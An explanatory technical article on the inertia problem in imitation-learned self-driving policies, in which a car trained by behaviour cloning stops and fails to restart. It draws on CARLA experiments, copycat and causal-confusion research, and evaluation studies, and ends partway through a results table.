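# The inertia problem in end-to-end driving: why a stopped vehicle may never start again

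## How a driving policy is trained by imitation, and why it is given its own speed

The inertia problem is a failure of self-driving software that learns by copying recorded driving, in which the car stops and then does not start again although nothing requires it to wait. In a typical case, the car correctly stops at a red light but stays there after the light turns green, with the road ahead clear and nobody crossing, until the test runs out of time. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named the failure in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* and traced it to the training data, in which a stopped car nearly always stays stopped. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still recorded cars stuck at green lights, even though the network's training included a signal meant to get them moving.

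A driving policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs what the car should do next. Engineers call the design end-to-end when one network handles every step from camera image to driving decision. In the older modular design, separate programs detect objects, plan a route and control the pedals, and a programmer can write a rule such as "go on green" into one of them. An end-to-end policy has that rule only if it learns it during training.

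### Copying an expert frame by frame

The simplest way to train such a policy is behaviour cloning. An expert drives, and a recorder stores, at each time step or frame i, the observation oᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

Here π(oᵢ; θ) is the action the policy would take on frame i, and ℓ measures its distance from the expert's action. In Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, ℓ is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. The 2019 study used the absolute difference, which correlates better with driving quality. Both are ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. The sum has no term for reaching the destination, and in its plain form it weights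 a frame of waiting at a light the same as the frame in which the car pulls away.

The method assumes that the observation determines the expert's action. This assumption fails at a junction, where the same image may precede a left turn one time and a right turn another. In 2017, Codevilla and colleagues dealt with this by recording the driver's intention along with the image. In their conditional imitation learning, the policy becomes π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), where the command cᵢ is one of four: follow the road, turn left, turn right or go straight at the next intersection. Their best network shares its image processing across all four commands and uses the command to select among separate final layers. In the simulated town where the training data was collected, it completed 88% of test trips, compared with 20% for a network without commands.

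### What a single image leaves out

A single image also doesn't show how fast the car is moving. A photograph of an empty, straight road looks the same from a car doing 10 km/h as from one doing 50. An expert who wants to travel at 35 presses the throttle in the first case and the brake in the second. A network given only the photograph must output the same action in both cases, and under a squared-error loss the best single output is the average of the expert's actions, which is wrong for both. Codevilla and colleagues argued in 2019 for feeding the measured speed to the policy because, without it, the network cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

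*Ignition* (2018) also added the current speed as an input, because its image-only network for a simulated racing car failed to apply the throttle on the starting line. The paper argues that the right pedal depends on image and speed together, since a car at rest should always accelerate while a fast car nearing a corner should brake. The training loss stayed about as high as before, so the result is weak evidence that the input helped. The claim about cars at rest holds on a race track but fails in a city, where a stopped car in the recorded driving is usually waiting.

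The standard policy of the 2019 study therefore has three inputs (one camera image, the measured speed and a navigation command) and three outputs (steering, throttle and brake). The image is shrunk to 200 by 88 pixels, and a 34-layer network reduces it to 512 numbers. A few small layers turn the speed into 128 numbers. Further layers combine the two sets and compute the controls. Speed thus has a short, direct path to the throttle and brake outputs, whereas the colour of a traffic light occupies only a handful of pixels and has to pass through the whole image network.

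Policies can drive without a speed input. The 2017 experiments included a one-fifth-scale truck whose speed estimates were so noisy that the researchers left them out, and it still drove a residential course with an average of 0.67 human interventions per run. A network can instead infer motion from several recent frames. The policy in Kieto (2026), *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, receives both kinds of input: a quarter of a second of past frames and the speed at each one.

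### A simulator and an expert that cheats

Most of the evidence on the inertia problem comes from CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4 (*CARLA*, 2017). A server program simulates the town, with its traffic, pedestrians and weather. A client program sends the server steering, throttle and brake commands and receives camera images and measurements such as the car's speed. Because the server computes everything in the town, it can also report the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian and the state of the traffic lights. Researchers call this privileged information because a real car's camera does not provide it. CARLA is still in use. Its *release 0.10.0* (2024) moved the simulator to Unreal Engine 5.5, and the developers expect the older version to remain alongside it.

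Early demonstrations in CARLA came from people. The driver who recorded the two hours of simulated data for the 2017 study ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so the data contained no examples of waiting at a red light. By 2019, Codevilla and colleagues had replaced the human with a scripted expert, a program that reads privileged information and obeys the rules of the road. It plans a route with a standard search algorithm and follows it with a PID controller, a feedback rule that sets the controls based on the size of the gap between the desired and actual state, how it has accumulated and how fast it is changing. The expert drives at 35 km/h on straight roads, slows to about 15 km/h in turns, and stops fully for a pedestrian or leading car less than 5 metres away. The simulator logs a frame every tenth of a second, so half a minute at a red light adds 300 frames. The resulting dataset,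 CARLA100, contains 100 hours of driving.

A scripted expert is inexpensive and can drive indefinitely, but it acts on information the policy cannot see. It can read a traffic light's colour from the simulator's records, while the policy must detect the change in the image. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such mismatches. They restricted a rule-based expert to lights and road users within the policy's camera view and made its braking rely less on exact measurements. They then retrained the same policy on a dataset of the same size. Its driving score on long routes (the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction) rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100, though the expert drove no better than before. Commonly used experts still have privileged access to the simulator. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving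 Planners?* (2026) lists two popular sources of demonstrations: the rule-based PDM-Lite, which Nguyen and colleagues also started from, and Think2Drive, which learned by trial and reward.

### Predicting a recording and driving a car

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) compares two ways researchers test a trained policy. In open-loop evaluation, the policy is given held-out recordings and scored on how closely its predictions match what the recorded driver did, without driving a car. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls the car, so its actions affect what happens next. A policy that fails to start at a green light loses little score in open-loop evaluation, because the recording continues and soon shows the expert's car moving, but in closed-loop evaluation the car is still stopped at the light.

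A network's prediction error on recorded driving can be a poor guide to how well it drives. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks in CARLA and compared their squared steering error on ordinary recordings with the share of trips they completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation in an unfamiliar town was only 0.39 in absolute value. Of two networks with similar prediction accuracy, one crashed in every trial and the other finished most of them. However, the networks controlled only the steering, while the expert's program controlled the throttle and brake, so the study does not bear directly on stopping and starting.

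In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a small network no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command. On nuScenes, a set of real-world recordings, it predicted the car's path over the next three seconds with an average error of 0.35 metres. The error was 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based system that also receives the car's motion. Blanking VAD's camera images barely changed its planned paths, but altering its speed input changed them greatly. Li and colleagues point to the data, 73.9% of which is straight driving, where keeping the present speed is close to correct. For a stopped car, that means staying put. A network can therefore score well on an open-loop test through the same habit that leaves a car stranded. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*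 (2026) similarly warns about shortcuts through the car's own motion data.

Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than path error does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score across seven methods. A composite score covering collisions, road boundaries and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight methods. Its best single component was progress along the route, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions reached only 0.45. Eight methods is a small sample, and closed-loop benchmarks also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) showed that the comfort score of Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, mostly measures how long a car stands still, with a correlation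 of 0.97 across eight models.

The gap between the two tests comes from distribution shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations that the expert's data lack. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that supervised learning assumes examples arrive independently from one fixed source, but a driver's next observation depends on the last action. The known bound on the resulting error grows with the square of the length of the drive. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the expert's frames and drives for T steps, it makes about εT initial mistakes. In the worst case, each one spoils all the remaining steps, up to T of them, which gives on the order of εT² spoiled steps. Kieto points out that at 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive already has T = 1,200.

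One remedy is to put mistakes into the training data on purpose. For 12 of its 120 minutes of simulated driving, the 2017 study added false steering signals that pushed the car off line, and kept only the driver's corrections as training targets. Without those 12 minutes, completed trips fell from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in a new one. The 2019 dataset also includes false steering signals. Both datasets therefore show how to return to the middle of the lane, but neither shows how to start again after stopping without cause, because a competent expert does not stop without cause. The closest examples are the brief moments after a light has changed or a queue has moved off.

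### Pedal commands, waypoints and target speeds

The policies of 2017 and 2019 output control commands directly. Many later ones output a plan that a conventional controller carries out. The plan often consists of waypoints, the positions the car should occupy at fixed intervals, such as every half second. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes how the controller calculates its target speed from the distance between waypoints, with wider spacing meaning a higher speed. When the plan is to stand still, all the waypoints fall on one spot. The target speed is then zero and the steering direction is undefined, so the controller needs extra rules for this case.

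Jaeger and colleagues tested an alternative that separates the path from the speed. Their network predicts a line to follow and, independently, assigns probabilities to the four target speeds their scripted expert used (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h). The controller aims for the probability-weighted average of these speeds. This version had a driving score of 50, against 49 for waypoints, a difference well within the noise. When the controller used the most probable speed instead of the average, the score dropped to 40 and collisions with other vehicles increased.

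How much a network needs the car's current speed as an input depends on what it outputs. A network that outputs pedal commands needs it because the right command depends on whether the car is already going fast enough. A network that outputs a target speed needs it less, since a separate controller can compare the target with the speedometer reading. A network that outputs waypoints falls in between, because where a car can be in half a second depends partly on its current speed. The case for the speed input is therefore strongest for the pedal-command policies in which researchers first measured the inertia problem. A separate controller also lets engineers add a hand-written restart rule without retraining the network.

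## How the link between low speed and no acceleration is learned, and why it keeps the car stopped

A policy that receives the car's speed as input can predict what an expert will do at a red light without detecting the light. The expert's car stands still with no throttle for almost the whole wait, so predicting no throttle at zero speed is nearly always correct. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues attributed the inertia problem to this false link between low speed and no acceleration.

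### One red light, frame by frame

In a hypothetical example, a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a recorder stores 10 frames a second, which gives 300 frames with zero speed and zero throttle. The light then changes, and the expert presses the throttle to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the next 5 frames, or half a second, the car's speed is still close to zero. All 305 are stationary frames, in which the expert's car is at or near zero speed.

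A predictor given only the speed has practically the same input on all 305 frames, so it has to produce one output for all of them. If it never accelerates, it is right on 300 frames, or 98.4%. Training on absolute error leads to an output of 0, the median, because raising the output slightly would add error on 300 frames and remove it on only 5. Under squared error, the best output is the mean, (5 × 0.7) / 305, or about 0.011, which is roughly 1% of full throttle and too little to move a car.

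A shorter wait barely changes the outcome. A 5-second stop gives 50 waiting frames and 5 starting frames, which raises the mean to 0.064 but leaves the median at 0. The median would rise above 0 only if the starting frames outnumbered the waiting frames, which requires a stop shorter than half a second.

Repeating the expert's last action is an even more accurate shortcut. A predictor that does this outputs 0 throughout the wait and is wrong on the first frame of the start, when the expert's action changes to 0.7. It is right again from the next frame on, so it makes one mistake in 305 frames. The frame it gets wrong is a changepoint, where the expert's action differs from what the previous actions predict.

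The table compares these shortcuts with two imperfect policies that do respond to the light.

| Predictor | Stop-or-go mistakes in 305 frames | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accelerates | 5 | 0.0115 | 0.0080 |
| Always outputs the mean, 0.011 | 5 | 0.0226 | 0.0079 |
| Repeats the expert's last action | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 |
| Starts on green, but also presses the throttle on 6 red frames | 6 | 0.0138 | 0.0096 |
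| Starts on green, with the pedal off by 0.05 on every frame | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0025 |

The policy with 6 false starts and the policy with the slightly inaccurate pedal would both get the car moving after the light changed. Yet on both measures, the first has a higher error than a policy that never accelerates, and the second has a higher error than one that repeats the last action.

### Why a network that can see the light may still ignore it

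A policy with a camera could do better than every row of the table by holding the throttle at 0 when the car is at rest, unless the light is green and the road is clear. The training loss doesn't rule this out, but once the network has learned the speed rule, reading the light can reduce the error only on the 5 starting frames. Codevilla and colleagues trained on batches of 120 frames. A random batch from the 305 frames above would contain about two of the starting frames, and a batch from a whole dataset, most of which has nothing to do with traffic lights, would usually contain fewer.

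Speed also has a shorter path to the outputs than the colour of the traffic light does. The colour alone doesn't determine whether a car can accelerate, because a car in a queue may face a green light and still have to wait for the car in front.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, put the competition between the two solutions into an inequality. On one side is the copycat, the best possible predictor of the expert's next action from the expert's past actions alone. On the other is the policy that drives best among all those the network can represent. Let ε_CP be the fraction of frames that are changepoints. Wen and colleagues assume for convenience that the copycat has a squared error of 1 at each changepoint and none elsewhere, so its average error is ε_CP. The best-driving policy also has some error on the expert's data, because the demonstrations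 are noisy, the network may be unable to represent the expert exactly, and training may not find the best fit. If θ* stands for that policy's parameters, the copycat has the lower training loss whenever

MSE(θ*) > ε_CP

In the red-light example, ε_CP is 1/305, or 0.33%. The throttle jumps by 0.7 rather than 1, so the copycat's average squared error is 0.0016. A policy that timed every start perfectly but set the pedal wrong by slightly more than 0.04 would have a higher loss.

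Under the inequality, copying becomes more likely as the expert drives more smoothly, because there are fewer changepoints and the right-hand side shrinks. It also becomes more likely as the task gets harder to learn, for instance from large camera images, because the left-hand side grows. The same reasoning led Wen and colleagues to give changepoints extra weight in training.

They describe the argument as "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". It compares the copycat with only one other policy. A third policy, such as one that repeats its last action except when the light changes, might drive well and also fit the data better than the copycat. They also assume that training finds the copycat easily because it is such a simple function. The inequality therefore shows when copying has a lower training loss than the best driving, but it doesn't prove that training will produce the copycat.

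### How smooth recorded driving is

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) measured how much the expert's action changes from one step to the next in CARLA100. Each action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for steering and one for acceleration, with negative acceleration meaning the brake. The squared size of the change was below 0.001 in 68.8% of steps, between 0.001 and 0.01 in 7.8%, between 0.01 and 0.1 in 14.3%, and 0.1 or more in 9.0%. Moving one control by about 0.03 gives a squared change of 0.001. Pulling away by raising acceleration from 0 to 0.7 gives 0.49, which is in the last group.

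These figures support the premise that the last action is usually a good guess, but they are less lopsided than the red-light example: 9.0% is far more than 1 in 305. They cover all driving, including turns, and do not separate out stationary frames. Not all of those steps are changepoints, because a predictor given several past actions can anticipate some large changes. In 2021, Wen and colleagues trained such a predictor on the expert's CARLA driving, and its average squared error was 0.016. This error is a measured counterpart of ε_CP, and the error of a policy that uses the view of the road must fall below it before the policy's training loss is lower than the copycat's.

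Wen and colleagues then trained the same kind of predictor on the driving of an imitation policy that receives several recent frames. The error fell to 0.0097, so the policy's actions were easier to predict from its past actions than the expert's were from theirs. They caution that this measures copying only indirectly. A car that stands still for a minute also produces perfectly predictable actions, so part of the drop may come from the car getting stuck.

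A policy can repeat its last action even when that action is not an explicit input. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this wider failure the copycat problem and proposed that it arises under two conditions: the expert's actions must be strongly correlated over time, and the policy must be able to recover past actions easily from its inputs. For example, two nearly identical camera frames show that the car is standing still, so the last throttle command was probably zero.

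They tested the idea on six simulated robots, giving each policy the two latest observations. In all six tasks, the previous nine actions predicted the next one more accurately for the imitator than for the expert. For Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. The more predictable a policy was relative to its expert, the smaller the share of the expert's reward it earned. Some imitators controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move from rest. This last observation is anecdotal, but it suggests that copying can keep a machine at rest even when, as in this running task, the demonstrations contain no long waits like those at red lights.

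### Causal confusion, or how an extra input can make a policy worse

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general problem of which copying is one form. Causal confusion means learning to act on something that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. Their example has two identical networks learning to drive from camera images. One network's images include the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's have the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error, but the first has learned to brake when the indicator is on. On the road it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the indicator is off, and the indicator stays off because the network does not brake.

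The dashboard story is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also ran tests on five standard tasks: a car climbing a hill, the Hopper robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained policies for each task with and without information about the previous action. In the games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. In the other two tasks, they added it to the list of inputs and gave the comparison policy random noise in its place. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies reached near-zero error on held-out data. The policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the extra input reduced the held-out error but also lowered the score in play.

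The researchers planted the previous action themselves, so these results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. For driving, they cite an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two networks that were identical except that one received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it covered 145 units of distance against 269 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though the counts varied so much that this difference alone would be weak evidence.

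More information can make the policy worse because using any input that correlates with the expert's action lowers the training loss, whether the input is a cause or a consequence of that action. The brake indicator is a consequence of the expert's previous action, which is usually the same as the current one. Once the policy is driving, its own actions switch the indicator on and off, so the indicator no longer shows what an expert would do. De Haan and colleagues use interventions to distinguish causes from consequences. If someone switched the indicator on by hand, the expert's braking would not change. A reliable policy therefore has to learn p(A | do(X)), the expert's action when someone sets the inputs X from outside, rather than p(A | X), the action that accompanies those inputs in the recordings.

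Speed is only partly like the brake indicator. A speed of zero is also a result of earlier braking, but speed affects what the expert does next, because the scripted expert in CARLA compares its speed with a target and sets the pedals accordingly. If something slowed the expert's car on a clear road, the expert would press the throttle harder. Low speed therefore causes more throttle on a clear road, even though red lights and queues make it correlate with less throttle in the data. This makes speed harder to deal with than the brake indicator, which a driver can do without.

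Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. They argue that the experiments by de Haan and colleagues involve no confounding in the strict sense, because the previous state and action are fully recorded and there is no hidden common cause. With unlimited data covering every situation, behaviour cloning would recover the right policy. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited network. The learner relies on inputs that predict the expert's action well, and its own actions then change those inputs. They see this as distribution shift made worse by feedback.

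Spencer and colleagues accept that a cause missing from the data would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. CARLA's scripted experts act on such causes because they have privileged information. Shao (2026), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies settings like this, where the expert knows things that the dataset lacks. Shao argues for giving the policy a history of observations, which can reveal some of the missing information, while correcting for the false correlations that come with it. The policy may therefore need this history even though it can lead to copying.

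For a stopped car, the two diagnoses rest on mostly the same facts. The recordings contain many cars at rest with a reason to wait, and very few at rest without one. But the diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the problem is a misleading input, the natural step is to find and remove it, whereas if the problem is distribution shift, the policy needs training that accounts for the situations it gets itself into.

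### Whether the inertia problem is a form of copying

In 2021 Wen and colleagues called the inertia problem a special case of the copycat problem, and Chuang and colleagues use the two names interchangeably. The two problems are closely alike when a policy receives an observation history (several recent frames together). Chuang and colleagues withheld the speed reading from all their policies and gave the standard one the current frame and six earlier ones. In many of its failures, the car still stopped for an obstacle and never restarted, so the failure does not require a speed input.

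Chuang and colleagues also tested whether the policy was inferring the car's motion from the frames. They selected recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, then replaced the six earlier frames with copies of the current one. This made the car appear to be standing still without changing the current view of the road. The policy's output changed to stopping in 40.88% of these cases. They interpret this as the policy repeating an apparent standstill and ignoring the scene. Part of the effect may instead arise because a motionless car in the middle of an open road is rare in the training data, and networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs.

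The standard 2019 policy, by contrast, receives one image and the current speed, so it generally cannot work out its last action. At 35 km/h, for example, you can't tell from the speed whether the driver was pressing the throttle or the brake. But a car at rest has almost certainly had no throttle, so at a standstill speed can stand in for the last action, and the speed rule and the copying rule give the same output.

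Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, found this kind of substitution in a simulated drone trained to fly through forests. In recorded frames, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the last velocity command changed the drone's next command by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. Lee then trained a policy without the last command, and it copied the measured velocity, which also reflects the previous action. Replacing the measured velocity changed that policy's next command by 1.17 metres per second.

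Copying also causes failures unrelated to restarting. Chuang and colleagues give the example of a moving car that brakes late or not at all for a pedestrian because its last action was to drive on. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) describes a car that fails to stop at a stop sign. A network that receives its past motion may learn to stop for the sign only when that motion shows the car already slowing down, as it always does in the expert's recordings. When the network drives, nothing triggers the slowing, so the car never stops. A car can also stand still without any copying, for instance because its network fails to detect that the light has changed.

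### The closed loop at a standstill

A wrong prediction on a few frames leads to a permanent stop only when the policy is controlling the car. For a policy that takes speed as an input, this happens as follows.

1. The car stops correctly at a red light, and its speed reads zero.
2. The network computes a throttle command from the image, the zero speed and the navigation command. The result is at or near zero.
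3. The car does not move, so the next frame has the same view and the same zero speed.
4. The network receives the same input and computes the same output, and the car goes back to step 2.

Let π(I, v, c) be the throttle that the network computes from image I, speed v and navigation command c, and let u_min be the smallest throttle that gets the car rolling. When the light changes, only the image changes. The car restarts only if

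π(I_green, 0, c) > u_min

The visual change alone has to lift the throttle over that threshold while the speed input still points to no acceleration. Suppose the green light raises the output from 0 to 0.05 and the car needs 0.2. The network has responded to the light, but the car stays still, and the following frames are no more likely to get it moving than the first. Something else in the scene usually changes, such as a car ahead pulling away or a pedestrian crossing, and that may push the output over the threshold. On an empty street, there may be no such change.

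*STEP* (2026) reports a comparable deadlock in physical robots. When successive commands hardly vary, they can be too weak to overcome static friction and the dead zones of the controls, so the robot does not move. *STEP* does not trace this to demonstrations of waiting, but the feedback loop is the same, because a command too weak to move the robot leaves its situation unchanged and the next command is much like the last.

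A policy that receives past frames as well as the current one can also use the light's change from red to green as a cue to start, but only briefly. With seven frames a tenth of a second apart, the change stays visible for about 0.6 seconds. After that, all seven frames show a green light and a stationary car. Expert recordings contain few such sequences because the expert pulls away promptly, and those they do contain probably come from queues, where waiting is correct. A policy that doesn't start in that time may therefore be less likely to move a second after the change than at the moment it happened.

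The same feedback keeps a moving car moving. Once the car is rolling at a few kilometres an hour, its speed matches recorded frames in which the expert was accelerating, so the network should output more acceleration. A stopped car lacks the small initial movement that would start this process.

Spencer and colleagues describe a braking version of the loop. A human driver approaching a yellow light may consider the timing of the light, the pedestrians and the previous action. The learner relies on the previous action because repeating it is nearly always right in the data. If the learner brakes by mistake, braking becomes the previous action at the next step, so the car keeps braking. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts (2022)* calls this repetition the "latching effect" and traces reports of it to 2006, when researchers noticed it in steering.

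A small steering error moves the car sideways, so the next image shows the lane from an angle that the expert's recordings rarely contain. The next prediction is then likely to be worse, and the error grows until the car leaves the lane or hits something. The error of a stopped car does not grow. Ten seconds after a missed green light, the car is still in the same place with the same input. Its speed and recent motion look like those in thousands of training frames, and it differs from the expert's car only in how long it has been there.

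A bound from Spencer and colleagues shows why duration matters. For a drive of T steps and an error rate ε on the expert's frames, the extra cost of the imitating policy is at most

min( T·C·u·ε, T²·ε )

Here u is the upper limit on the penalty for a single wrong action, and C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does. In the red-light example, the expert spends 5 frames at rest in front of a green light. A policy that stays stuck for a minute spends 600 frames there, so C is at least 120. A small C would keep the total penalty roughly proportional to the length of the drive. With a C this large, that guarantee is weak, and an error that is rare in the recordings can take up most of the drive.

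### Why a good score on recordings does not rule it out

In open-loop evaluation, a held-out recording continues regardless of what the policy predicts, so a missed start adds little error. In the red-light example, a policy that never accelerates gets 5 frames wrong, and one that repeats the last action gets one wrong. New recordings by the same expert contain waiting and starting in the same proportions as the training data, so the shortcut scores well on them too. Chuang and colleagues point out that this is not overfitting, because the error is low on both training and held-out data.

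The weakness becomes visible when held-out error is measured separately on ordinary frames and at changepoints. In 2021, Wen and colleagues compared a policy that sees one frame with a policy that sees several, both with a speed input. The multi-frame policy had lower error on ordinary frames but higher error at changepoints. Ordinary frames are far more numerous, so they dominate any average. In a CARLA test with dense traffic, the multi-frame policy completed 33.0% of its drives (with a spread of about 4 points between runs), and the single-frame policy completed 42.7% (with a spread of about 9 points).

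In their 2018 study of steering, Codevilla and colleagues tried multiplying each error by the car's speed, because they reasoned that mistakes matter more at high speed. The weighted error matched driving success no better than plain absolute error did. For the throttle, this weighting would make the measure worse, because a failure to start happens at zero speed and would get zero weight. Codevilla and colleagues also reasoned that random errors may cause only slight wobbling, while a steady error in one direction eventually causes a crash. A stuck car's throttle error is steady, since every frame is wrong in the same direction.

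The drone experiment shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. On 5,000 held-out frames of expert flight, Lee's policy had a median error of 0.02 metres per second and chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of frames, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee also collected frames from flights by a retrained version of the policy and had the expert label them. On those frames, the original policy's error was 0.50 metres per second, 25 times as high. The drone crashed or ran out of time, and Lee does not report it freezing in place, so the result is evidence about testing rather than about stopping.

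Scoring a policy on the situations it reaches itself avoids this blind spot, but requires knowing what the expert would have done there. In CARLA the expert is a program, so it can label any frame. Wen and colleagues used it to compute the error on frames from their policies' own drives, both for ordinary behaviour cloning from several frames and for the version that gives changepoints extra weight. With a speed input, the error was 0.11 for ordinary cloning and 0.07 for the weighted version. Without it, the errors were 0.40 and 0.16. The weighted version also completed more drives in both settings.

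## The CARLA experiments that exposed the problem

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues measured the inertia problem while testing whether behaviour cloning improves with more demonstrations. They trained the same network design on between 2 and 100 hours of one expert's driving and let each policy drive in CARLA. The policies trained on more data got stuck more often. In one test setting, the policy trained on 100 hours drove much worse than the one trained on 10.

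### A hundred hours in one town

To build the CARLA100 dataset, the researchers recorded more than 400 hours of driving by their scripted expert. They used simple rules to filter out simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases, which left 100 hours, or 3.6 million time steps. The dataset has 2,373 drives of one to five minutes each, all in CARLA's Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road. Each drive has 30 to 70 other vehicles, 50 to 100 pedestrians and one of four weather settings: clear noon, noon after rain, heavy rain at noon, or clear sunset.

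The expert never overtakes or changes lanes, so it stays behind a stopped vehicle until that vehicle moves, which adds stationary frames to those recorded at red lights. For every frame, the dataset also stores three numbers between 0 and 1 showing how strongly pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights are slowing the expert down. These numbers make it possible to count stationary frames by cause, but Codevilla and colleagues don't report such a count. They call the probability that a stopped car stays stopped "overwhelming" but give no figure.

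In each second of driving in the dataset, there is a 10% chance that a steering disturbance begins. It pushes the steering smoothly off course by up to 0.15 and back again over half a second to two seconds. There are no equivalent disturbances for the pedals. If one had stopped the car on a clear road, the dataset would have recorded the expert pulling away with no traffic light or queue involved.

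### A test that ends at the first collision

The researchers also designed a new driving test, NoCrash, with 25 routes in each of two towns. The policy drives each route with empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. The training data does not include Town 2, which has 1.4 km of road, or two of the six weather settings, both of which combine a sunset with rain or wet roads.

A NoCrash drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination within a time limit. Any collision above a fixed force ends the drive as a failure. In CARLA's original benchmark, a car that crashed on the way still succeeded if it arrived in time. Running a red light does not end a NoCrash drive, but the researchers count these violations separately.

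Under these rules, inertia usually shows up as a timeout, because a stationary car does not drive into anything. A policy that ignores red lights is penalized only if it crashes, while one that stops for them has to start again to finish the drive. *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a scripted expert in dense traffic. The expert completed more drives when it was allowed to ignore traffic lights, because it timed out much less often, although it also had more collisions.

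The time limit is still generous on an empty street. According to Prakash and colleagues, it is the time needed to cover the shortest route at 5 km/h. NoCrash adapts its routes from the original benchmark. *On Building End-to-End Driving Models Through Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, reports that the comparable routes in Town 2 of that benchmark average 360 metres. A car has about 260 seconds to finish a route of that length, which takes 37 seconds at the expert's cruising speed. A stop at a red light lasts 5 to 8 seconds on average, so a car could wait at several lights and still arrive in time.

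### Inertia failures rose with training data

Codevilla and colleagues counted a drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of data, four times for each amount, with different random seeds to vary such things as the network's starting values and the order in which it received the frames. The policy, CILRS, has an extra output that predicts the car's speed and was meant to reduce inertia.

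With more training data, a larger share of drives failed because of inertia. The researchers plotted these shares in a graph but gave no table of values. More data also did not reliably improve driving overall. In most settings, models trained on only 10 hours of data had the best success rates, particularly in dense traffic and in unfamiliar towns or weather.

The researchers had first trained the image-processing part of these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to give them general visual features before they learned to drive. To check whether this affected the result, they repeated the comparison without ImageNet. Inertia failures again became more common with more data.

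In this second comparison, without ImageNet, success rates were instead highest with 100 hours of data, though still lower than those achievable with ImageNet and less data. More data can therefore raise a policy's overall success rate while making it more likely to get stuck, if it prevents more failures of other kinds than it adds through inertia. The overall success rate would then hide the inertia problem.

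### How the drives ended

Codevilla and colleagues also broke down how drives ended for CILRS policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of data. The table below shows the percentage of drives that succeeded and the percentage that timed out. The rest ended in collisions.

| Town and weather | Traffic | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeout, 10 hours | Timeout, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
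| Known town, known weather | Empty | 97.33 | 96.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| | Regular | 83.33 | 87.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 |
| | Dense | 42.67 | 41.67 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| Known town, new weather | Empty | 98.67 | 98.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| | Regular | 77.33 | 80.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Dense | 47.33 | 38.00 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| New town, known weather | Empty | 66.00 | 72.33 | 12.67 | 7.67 |
| | Regular | 49.67 | 49.00 | 12.00 | 10.33 |
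| | Dense | 23.00 | 21.00 | 5.33 | 9.00 |
| New town, new weather | Empty | 90.67 | 55.33 | 4.00 | 42.00 |
| | Regular | 56.67 | 42.67 | 6.00 | 28.00 |
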